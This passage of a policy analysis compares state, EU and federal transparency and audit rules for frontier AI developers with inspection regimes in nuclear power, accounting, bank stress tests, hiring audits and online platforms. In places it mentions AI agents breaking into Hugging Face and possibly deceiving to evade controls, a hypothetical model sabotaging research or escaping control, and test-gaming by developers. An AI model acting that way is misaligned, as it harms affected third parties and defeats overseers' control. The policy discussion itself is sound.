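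These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

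A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This resembles the log of changes that Stelling and colleagues wanted. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. A company that considered a change like Anthropic's to CB-2 only a clarification might decide that it didn't have to publish a justification.

When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries.

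Officials receive some information that the public does not. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

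The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. The legislature exempted them because they may contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold some passages, but a weaker one for withholding every report in full indefinitely. Under the Tshwane Principles, officials would instead release the harmless parts and set a date or event that ends the secrecy.

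The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If thieves copied M's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the main heading for stolen weights until it led to death or bodily injury. By then it would be too late for the state to help prevent the harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured no one, so it would probably have qualified only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Whether it met that test is debatable.

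A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. These terms are stricter than Transluce's contract, which lets OpenAI ask for the removal of any non-public information. The law doesn't allow a developer to redact a test result because it is embarrassing, but nobody outside the company has to approve redactions. A developer that wrongly called such a result a trade secret might therefore never be challenged.

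The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but not if they tell a journalist. An embedded evaluator would probably not qualify for this protection, because she isn't the developer's employee.

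### New York's RAISE Act

New York rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the start date as 1 January 2027. The published documents, the grounds for redaction and the quarterly summaries are nearly the same as in California. The summaries go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator.

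The main difference is that a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A company can't delay the deadline by leaving its internal investigation unfinished. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can choose to share incident reports with other government bodies, including the attorney general. These reports remain exempt from public records requests.

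The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets the office write further rules, including new duties to report or publish information after an incident. This could be the most important difference between the two laws, because if the quarterly summaries turned out to be too vague, New York's regulator could ask for more without a new statute. The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so the public can at least see which companies the state oversees.

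### Who receives the Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains most of the same duties and adds an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require such audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

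The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's disclosure duties and with its own framework, but doesn't have to decide whether its models are safe. Suppose the developer promised to test every new version of a model for hacking ability, but skipped two of the last nine. The auditor would report this as a deviation. If the developer had promised only to test "where appropriate", skipping those two tests might comply.

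Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. It is unclear whether a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would count as a financial interest. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for her work, including the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may bind her to confidentiality, ban her from taking notes and require her to read documents at its offices.

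Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same deadline for sending the report to the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general also receives the report. But the Act only requires the developer to send these officials the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the developer must give them access "with redactions", which are allowed on the same grounds as in the published copy.

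The Act doesn't routinely require the developer to give officials the full report, so it stays with the developer and perhaps the auditor unless officials obtain it some other way. The attorney general might get it in a lawsuit, for example. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might obtain unredacted reports, because the Act exempts any in their possession from public records requests.

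This restriction is hard to justify. The attorney general is not a rival who could exploit the developer's trade secrets. Under the Act, officials already receive confidential incident reports and must restrict internal-use reports to staff who need to know. Every extra copy does give hackers another chance, but officials could avoid that risk by reading the full report at the developer's offices, as the auditor may have to read the developer's files.

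The public report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information she reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest. Illinois doesn't require the auditor to disclose her fee, but readers should learn far more about her than they could from the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined.

In Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, an industry group, objected that no American company was accredited to audit frontier models. Scott Weiser of the Secure AI Project answered that there are ways to audit the companies. The Act requires "demonstrated competence", not accreditation, so the lack of accredited auditors doesn't make the audits impossible, but developers have a lot of freedom to decide who is competent. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally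 accepted standards, which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

The penalties are another weakness. A developer that skipped its audit would face a fine of at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine is no higher than Brundage and colleagues' estimate of what an audit giving moderate assurance would cost. Complying in the first year might therefore save a company no money, though it would also have to consider its reputation.

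### The European Union's confidential files

Under the EU AI Act, officials can obtain much fuller documents. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The developer must also publish a summary of the training content and give firms that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. None of the three American laws imposes an equivalent duty to customers.

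Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a detailed report on each model, normally by the time they release it.

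The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of these documents only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Article 78 requires officials to protect the trade secrets in what they receive. M's developer could more easily hide a weak test result from the public under the Code than under SB 53. But the AI Office should have the model report and could ask about the result, whereas California's officials might have only the published summary.

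The Code requires a first incident report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt, a case that California's definition does not cover.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
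| Main dates | In force since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| The public | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Same as California | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summary of training content; other summaries where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Officials only | Quarterly summaries of internal risks; incident reports | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model reports; technical documentation; incident reports |
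| Firms that build on the model | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Information on capabilities and limits |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same, even for the copy of the audit that officials receive | Safeguards and sensitive commercial information, in public summaries |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days |
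| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluations under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws do nearly the opposite of what Kolt and colleagues propose. They require developers to disclose a good deal to the public, a little more to officials, and nothing specifically to rival developers or independent experts. If M's developer reported a near-disaster to California, its competitors might learn of it only from an annual report that combines all the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

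CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that four measures recur in American and international laws and bills on frontier models, beginning with a safety framework that the developer keeps up to date. It also observes that the successful state bills were modest and mirrored industry practice. That made them easier to pass, but some developers were already publishing much of the information they require. Their main contribution is to require the rest of the industry to disclose it too and to make false statements punishable.

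### Auditors in California and the White House Accord

California has no audit requirement like the one in Illinois. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, contained a section on outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left that section out of SB 53 but predicted that audits might return under the next governor.

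Newsom moved sooner than that. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he signed two laws on auditors and then ordered state agencies to speed up their implementation. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Both laws address who is fit to do an audit, the problem Kudon raised in Illinois. An Illinois developer could choose its auditor from California's registry, if the registry is running by 2028.

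On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that go much further but are not yet law. California would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the reporting plan by Kolt and colleagues, was one of the experts who advised on the recommendations.

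The federal government has relied on a promise. The companies that signed the White House Accord in September agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. CNA reports that officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December and set dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The controls should check, among other things, that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
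- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance with the Accord.

None of these milestones gives regulators, customers, other signatories or anyone else outside the company a right to see what the auditor finds. The board committee is the most likely reader of the auditor's report, since it will review compliance. The milestones also don't specify what the auditor will examine or who may choose the auditor, so six companies could each hire an auditor to do a different job.

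The Accord could still produce useful information indirectly. If a company announced that its auditor had found its models safe, state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would apply to the announcement. But a company could avoid those bans by saying nothing about the audit. The simplest improvement would be for the signatories to publish the auditor's name and the audit's scope and conclusion, none of which would help an attacker much.

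### Proposals in Congress

Neither of two federal AI proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Wiblin thinks the new Congress could probably find the 60 Senate votes that a bill normally needs. Overriding a veto would require every Democrat's vote, plus those of 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. Wiblin sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could attract majorities that large. Legislators would then hear of incidents directly, whereas the state laws let officials decide whether to pass incident reports on to them.

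A federal law might also override the state laws, and President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that pushes for a single national policy. The states have partly prepared for this. All three let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state designates one. New York still requires a copy of each report, and Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. California sets neither condition, so its officials could end up knowing less than federal officials about incidents at companies based in the state.

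### Carnegie's assessment and the evidence on compliance

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Governments that regulate AI too early may lock in bad rules, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 requires companies to produce evidence now, so that lawmakers can write better rules later.

Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step. They argue that California will shape its management of AI risk for years through early choices such as which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports by urgency. They want the state to strengthen its system of outside evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The law's narrow definition of an incident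 supports their concern about whether the state will receive enough information.

They also write that this approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. SB 53 only partly supports this. Officials receive summaries and incident reports, and the attorney general can sue, but the law includes no audits or routine inspections. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants a stronger federal law, but its description of the statute is accurate.

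Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations it concerns. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. All three finished their work on the report before moving, and the report discloses the moves. Their expertise is valuable, but readers should bear the moves in mind when the report describes the companies as trustworthy sources of technical knowledge.

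There is little evidence on whether developers are complying. Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge a law that had been in force for only a month. The state's first summaries of incidents and of whistleblowers' reports are due by 1 January 2027, and both will combine cases and leave out names. Outsiders can already check a few things, including when system cards are published. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on the day its release began, as SB 53 requires. Before the law existed, Google was weeks late with its safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's timing is weak evidence that the law works, because it is only one case and OpenAI often published system cards before the law required them.

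Outsiders have almost no way to check whether developers comply with the confidential duties. If a developer sent the Office of Emergency Services two vague pages every quarter, the public would not know. The office could help, without revealing any secrets, by publishing how many summaries each developer filed, how many arrived late and how often it asked for more detail.

### Release dates or calendar dates

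Kolt and colleagues left open whether developers should report at fixed times or when a model reaches a given level of capability or risk, and whether officials should receive the information before outside experts. Under the American laws, the public documents are mostly due when a developer releases a model, summaries of internal risk are due at fixed times, and incident reports have their own deadlines.

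Release is a convenient trigger for disclosure because developers already test their models and write system cards at that stage, and customers get the information when they first need it. Anyone can also see when a model is on sale without its report. But a launch is a bad time to write a careful report. If the report can delay the product, its writers will be under pressure to finish quickly, and the company's safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help them.

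A greater problem is that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Suppose M's developer finishes training on 1 March, sets M to work on AI research the same day and releases it on 1 September. During those 184 days, thieves could steal the weights, or M could sabotage the research. If the duty to disclose began at release, the developer wouldn't have to tell the public anything during that time, or ever if it kept M for itself. The American laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't trigger a transparency report. Such a rule also gives a secretive company a small incentive to hold back its strongest models.

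OpenAI warned the public about Astra's cyber capabilities almost four weeks before releasing it. SB 53 did not require a transparency report until the release, so the warning was voluntary.

Under quarterly reporting, M would appear in the January to March report, soon after it started work. The report would not hold up a product, so the staff would have less reason to rush. But M could have been running for a few months before anyone outside heard about it, and readers would in effect be using evidence about the last model to judge the next one. This is reasonable while models improve gradually and developers keep their safeguards strong enough for the models they might train in the next six months. It is much less reasonable if AI starts to speed up AI research, because models could then improve more in a quarter than the safeguards allow for.

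Lawmakers could instead require a report before any internal use begins. That would cover every model before it could do harm, but it would bring back the rush at an earlier stage, and developers would strongly resist announcing models they had not yet released. Developers could send officials a short notice at that point without telling the public about the model.

Quarterly reports can't completely replace disclosure at release, since a customer who buys M in January shouldn't have to wait until April to learn its limits. Customers need a short factual document at release. Officials need a fuller report every quarter, and immediate notice if a model reaches a dangerous threshold in between. The public could get a redacted version of the quarterly report a few months later, when it would reveal less about the company's plans. Anthropic's regular risk reports already cover some of its internal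 models, so regular reporting of this kind is practicable.

The American laws come close to this arrangement, but they keep the quarterly summaries from the public and allow other reporting schedules. New York allows a different schedule only if its office agrees. California lets the developer specify any other "reasonable schedule" and only requires it to notify the state, so M's developer could propose to report twice a year, and officials who objected would have to argue that this was unreasonable.

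## Open and closed inspection in other industries

Other industries have tried both closed and open inspection, some for decades. At least one closed system seems to work, even though some open ones have plainly failed. AI audits can be closed too. Illinois will let developers keep the full text of their audits from officials, and METR and Redwood's detailed findings about OpenAI's monitoring system remain private. Critics argue that closed audits fail, because a company that can hide a bad result has little reason to fix the fault.

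### Confidential ratings for nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best argument for closed inspection. American utilities founded it after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. INPO's teams evaluate each plant, rate its performance, and share the rating with the plant's managers but not the public.

*Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an American Nuclear Society interview, describes how INPO's system works today. INPO collects data on everything from single components to the number of events at a plant. A utility's head office can use the data to compare its plants with the rest of the industry. If a peer review or continuous monitoring reveals a large enough gap, INPO tells the plant what to improve.

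The pressure to improve comes largely from other utilities. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, explains that the industry gave INPO ample authority to press its members for change because one utility's conduct affects all the others. The effect is partly financial, because under the federal Price-Anderson Act the operators of other reactors must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. In *Why is INPO far more effective than*, the commentator Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it led utilities to set up INPO though no law required it. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

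An owner who ignored INPO would therefore face fellow utilities that share the bill for an accident, insurers that could refuse cover, and a regulator that could close the plant. INPO was never meant to replace that regulator. In 1990 two congressmen asked Congress's audit office to review how the NRC worked with INPO. In their letter, summarised in GAO (1991), they treated INPO's evaluations as a possible supplement to the NRC's own work. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar body for oil companies. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

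It is hard to tell how much INPO has improved safety. American plants have run more safely since 1979, but the NRC also tightened its rules and the operators gained experience. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no comparable group outside it. Plant staff may well be franker with visiting engineers when they know the rating will stay private, but nobody can measure the difference because INPO keeps every plant's rating private. INPO's record shows that an industry can sustain a demanding closed system for more than 40 years, but not that secrecy made the plants safer.

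### A year to fix the fault

Brundage and colleagues take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as a model for supervising AI auditors. The PCAOB publishes some of the faults its inspectors find in audit firms and withholds others for a year. The inspectors examine a sample of a firm's audits and its quality control, which includes the supervision and checks that should prevent bad audits. The public part of the report covers the audits. The PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass* explains that the Board decided early on to include only the most serious kinds of deficiency in that part.

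The Board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them to the Board's satisfaction. The firm can first ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Board, to review the decision. According to the PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, publication means that the firm made too little effort or progress on those particular criticisms during the year, and is not a broad verdict on the firm. The Board still uses the rule, and on 1 September 2026 it added the private criticisms to two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026).

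A regulator might delay publishing a fault to give the firm a financial reason to fix it. Suppose a firm can fix a fault for $2 million and would lose $5 million in business if clients read about it. If the regulator will publish only unfixed faults, the firm spends the $2 million to avoid losing $5 million. If the regulator publishes at once, the firm loses the $5 million anyway, and if a later fix would win back only $1 million, it leaves the fault unfixed.

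But the delay makes firms less careful before an inspection. Suppose inspectors have an even chance of finding the fault. Under immediate publication the firm expects to lose 2.5, so it fixes the fault for 2 before the inspection. Under delayed publication it can wait and pay the 2 only if inspectors find the fault, which costs it 1 on average. Immediate publication is therefore better at preventing faults, though delayed publication is better at getting known ones fixed. That is a reasonable basis for the PCAOB's division, since a firm can still improve its supervision but can't undo a bad audit that investors have relied on.

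Some evidence suggests that firms have reason to fear publication. Researchers examined 158 published quality-control reports from 2004 to 2012 on the smaller firms that the Board inspects every three years. Firms' decisions to deregister, and so give up auditing listed companies, depended partly on how many deficiencies the Board had disclosed. Clients dismissed these auditors, or the auditors resigned, mostly within a year of publication. The researchers concluded that disclosure motivates better auditing. They may be right, but they observed departures rather than audit quality, and their sample contained only firms that had failed to fix their faults. The rule's main benefit should be among firms that fixed their faults in private, which the published reports leave out.

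The faults that the Board publishes immediately are hard to interpret too. The number of serious deficiencies at the four largest firms has recently fallen sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) puts the probability that this happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. Better audits, a change in how the inspectors work or a more lenient regulator could explain the fall, and the post criticizes the Board for not saying which. The Board warns in its *2025 inspections procedures* that an inspection report is not a balanced report card and that its inspectors don't try to find every deficiency. If AI auditors published a count of faults each year, readers would need to know how hard the auditors had looked before taking a falling count as good news.

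### Publishing the models behind bank stress tests

A stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses the results to decide how much capital each large bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The Fed has long published the scenario and each bank's result. The dispute is about its models, the equations that turn a scenario into losses.

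Publishing bank stress test results has a good record. In the first test, in 2009, officials found that 10 of the 19 largest US banks needed another $75 billion in total. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who was at the Treasury at the time, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten found private money within six months. However, officials could safely announce these weaknesses because the government had promised to supply any capital that the banks couldn't raise. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013), in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, argue that without this promise the weak banks would almost certainly have suffered runs.

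Until 2018 the Federal Reserve described its stress test models only in broad terms, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to release more about certain equations and to show how the models worked on hypothetical loans. Banks wanted the remaining details disclosed too, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve released the full models and proposed to publish them every year for public comment. The governors approved the final rule by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026).

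Supporters of the change have a fair complaint. Volkova, in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, quotes Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of bank supervision, as saying that the tests had offered no meaningful appeals process and that their results swung unreasonably from year to year. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, adds that nobody outside the regulator can check the accuracy of a confidential model. Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, show in a theoretical model that secrecy can also lead banks to avoid some socially valuable investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can correct this by making the test easier, but disclosing part of its stress test model may still be best, for instance when banks have a strong appetite for risk. Similarly, an AI developer that can't find out what the White House tests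 for might drop a capability that network defenders would have used.

Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, predicts in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will exploit the published models by moving into assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expects banks to object when a model sets their capital requirements too high but not when it sets them too low, so that each round of comments lowers the requirements a little. The Federal Reserve's proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

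His main example of gaming comes from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars, and they were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at a prohibitive price. Supervisors eventually noticed and dealt with the problem.

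This example is weaker evidence for keeping models secret than Barr suggests, because the Federal Reserve kept most details of its models secret for much of that time, and the banks needed only a good idea of the scenario. Supervisors stopped the practice by examining what the banks were doing and using their judgement. A developer could cheat on a safety test in a similar way by running an expensive filter while the auditor is present and switching it off afterwards. A surprise visit might prevent that, but keeping the questions secret wouldn't.

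### The published test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The worst failure of an open test involved Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that guarantee a large share of American mortgages. From 2002 to 2008, their regulator used a stress test that the law required it to publish in enough detail for anyone to run. Both companies reported more than the required capital in all 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

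*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) investigated what had gone wrong by rebuilding the part of the test that covered the most common type of mortgage. It ran the published equations on a large set of loans and compared the forecasts with what borrowers did between 2000 and 2010. During the crisis, about four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model had predicted.

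The regulator had estimated the model on mortgages from 1979 to 1997 and never updated it, even though lenders had changed how they chose borrowers. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated it every quarter and added data such as credit scores, the test showed a shortage of capital a year before the collapse. The scenario was also too mild, since it assumed house prices would fall by 11% and they actually fell by 18%. If the scenario had used the actual fall, the improved model would have given a warning at the end of 2006.

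Publication may have contributed in two ways. Any change to the model had to go through a slow public process, which may have discouraged the regulator from updating it. In their 2013 version, Frame and colleagues also argue that the companies could see which risks the model missed, such as borrowers with weak credit histories, and take on more of them. But the 2015 version calls the disclosure rule only one potential reason for the lack of updates, and the two companies had enough political power to make any change difficult. The stress test also usually required less capital than a separate legal minimum, so the companies had little to gain by lowering its result. Without a similar regulator that kept its model secret to compare against, no one can say how much of the damage was due to publication.

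The case also counts against expecting outsiders to catch a regulator's mistakes. Anyone could have checked this model, yet three prominent economists who examined the standard in 2002 put the risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" for a company that met it. Frame and colleagues could expose the faults because the equations were public, but they did so years after the collapse.

The Federal Reserve's new rule will provide a better test of these arguments. In 2027, the Federal Reserve will for the first time use the models that have gone through public comment, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. There is already a sign of the delay Barr feared. During the comment process, the Federal Reserve proposed freezing banks' capital buffers instead of updating them from the 2026 test. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress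 Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the frozen levels were outdated.

### Hiring audits that few employers posted

New York City's Local Law 144 relies almost entirely on publication. Since July 2023, employers that use automated software to choose among applicants have had to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, post the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the software's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Applicants, journalists and lawyers are supposed to read the ratios and put pressure on employers with low ones.

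For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and applicant notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices from 13. A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers have a lot of discretion in deciding whether their software falls under it. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have ignored the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Employers with poor ratios also have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published results may well be better than is typical.

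Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises the same project, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits. That leaves the city's enforcement agency as their main reader. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, judged the agency's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the agency reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

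The failure of Local Law 144 suggests that a duty to publish needs active enforcement, especially when the company decides whether the duty applies. Most employers published nothing, and the agency responsible for enforcing the law missed most of the likely violations. The failure is therefore weak evidence against publication itself.

### Redacted audits of online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines publication with private disclosure to regulators. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. They send the full report to the European Commission and a national regulator, and later publish it. They may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version if they give the regulators their reasons. If the audit is critical of a company, the company must also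 report what it has done about the auditor's recommendations. Google (2025) published a "Non-Confidential Version" of this follow-up report.

Although the platforms pay their auditors, the first audits were mostly critical. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by audit-firm staff, reports that 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion, which means that the auditor found at least some failure to comply. The second round covered 23 services, and the audit firm KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation than on any other subject.

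Those figures don't show how thorough the audits were. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), which draws on most of the first reports, criticises unjustified gaps in what the auditors covered. It also finds that the auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or to assess the broader risks of recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that users see. An auditor can more easily confirm that a platform has a complaints form than decide whether its recommendations harm teenagers. The audit reports do disclose the benchmarks by which the platforms defined their own compliance, so critics can at least argue that a benchmark is too low.

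Even flawed reports have been of some use to officials. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and national regulators used the first year's risk assessments and audits to identify the most common dangers across the EU. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studies the first reports as a response to outsiders' common and long-standing doubts about the accuracy and completeness of what platforms disclose about themselves. Neither paper measures whether the platforms became safer, and two rounds of audits may be too few to tell.

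### What carries over to AI developers

INPO can keep its ratings secret partly because the NRC could still close a dangerous plant. Most AI developers have no regulator of that kind. CAISSI has little money and no licensing powers, and California's officials receive summaries they have no routine way to check. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it had to rely on export-control powers. The EU's AI Office comes closer, because it can demand technical documents and impose fines. Lawmakers who want to copy INPO should build up the public regulator first.

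The nuclear industry's shared liability has no equivalent in AI either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no law made Anthropic or Google help pay for the damage. Developers share some political risk, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, but rivals might also gain that company's customers. Legislators could create a pool like the one for nuclear accidents and require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for audits, but they have little data for pricing a risk with hardly any precedents.

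Utilities could also share their problems with fairly little commercial risk, because most served separate territories and did not compete for customers. AI developers sell similar products to the same people and recruit each other's staff. INPO's inspectors are experienced plant operators, so the AI equivalent would be OpenAI's engineers inspecting Anthropic. Nonprofit evaluators are a more realistic choice. METR's 2026 assessment of internal models at four companies is the nearest thing so far to INPO's comparison of plants, though METR depends on the companies' permission in a way that INPO does not.

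The risk of gaming is almost the same for AI. Fannie Mae's regulator published its model and did not update it as the mortgage market changed, and AI models change faster than mortgages do. Legislators could therefore set the aims in law and let the regulator change the tests without a year of public comment. Barr suggests going further for banks, by setting capital requirements separately from stress tests and using the tests mainly for information. Developers would have less reason to game a test that triggered no automatic restriction, but a bad result would then matter only if officials chose to act on it.

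New York City's Local Law 144 shows the risk of letting companies judge whether a law covers them. The state laws on frontier models should avoid the worst of this problem because they define coverage mostly by computing power and revenue, which a developer can't easily dispute. Developers still decide, however, whether a change to their framework is material. The Illinois audits could also repeat a weakness of the DSA audits, because the auditor will measure each developer partly against the developer's own promises. The DSA handles secrets better than Illinois does, though, since its regulators receive the passages that the public can't see.

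The PCAOB's deadline is perhaps the easiest part to borrow, but AI developers would need a shorter one. A company may replace a model within 12 months, and the weakness would then become public only after it had stopped mattering. The regulator would also have to withhold the method of attack and publish only the weakness's existence and seriousness, a precaution that accounting doesn't need.

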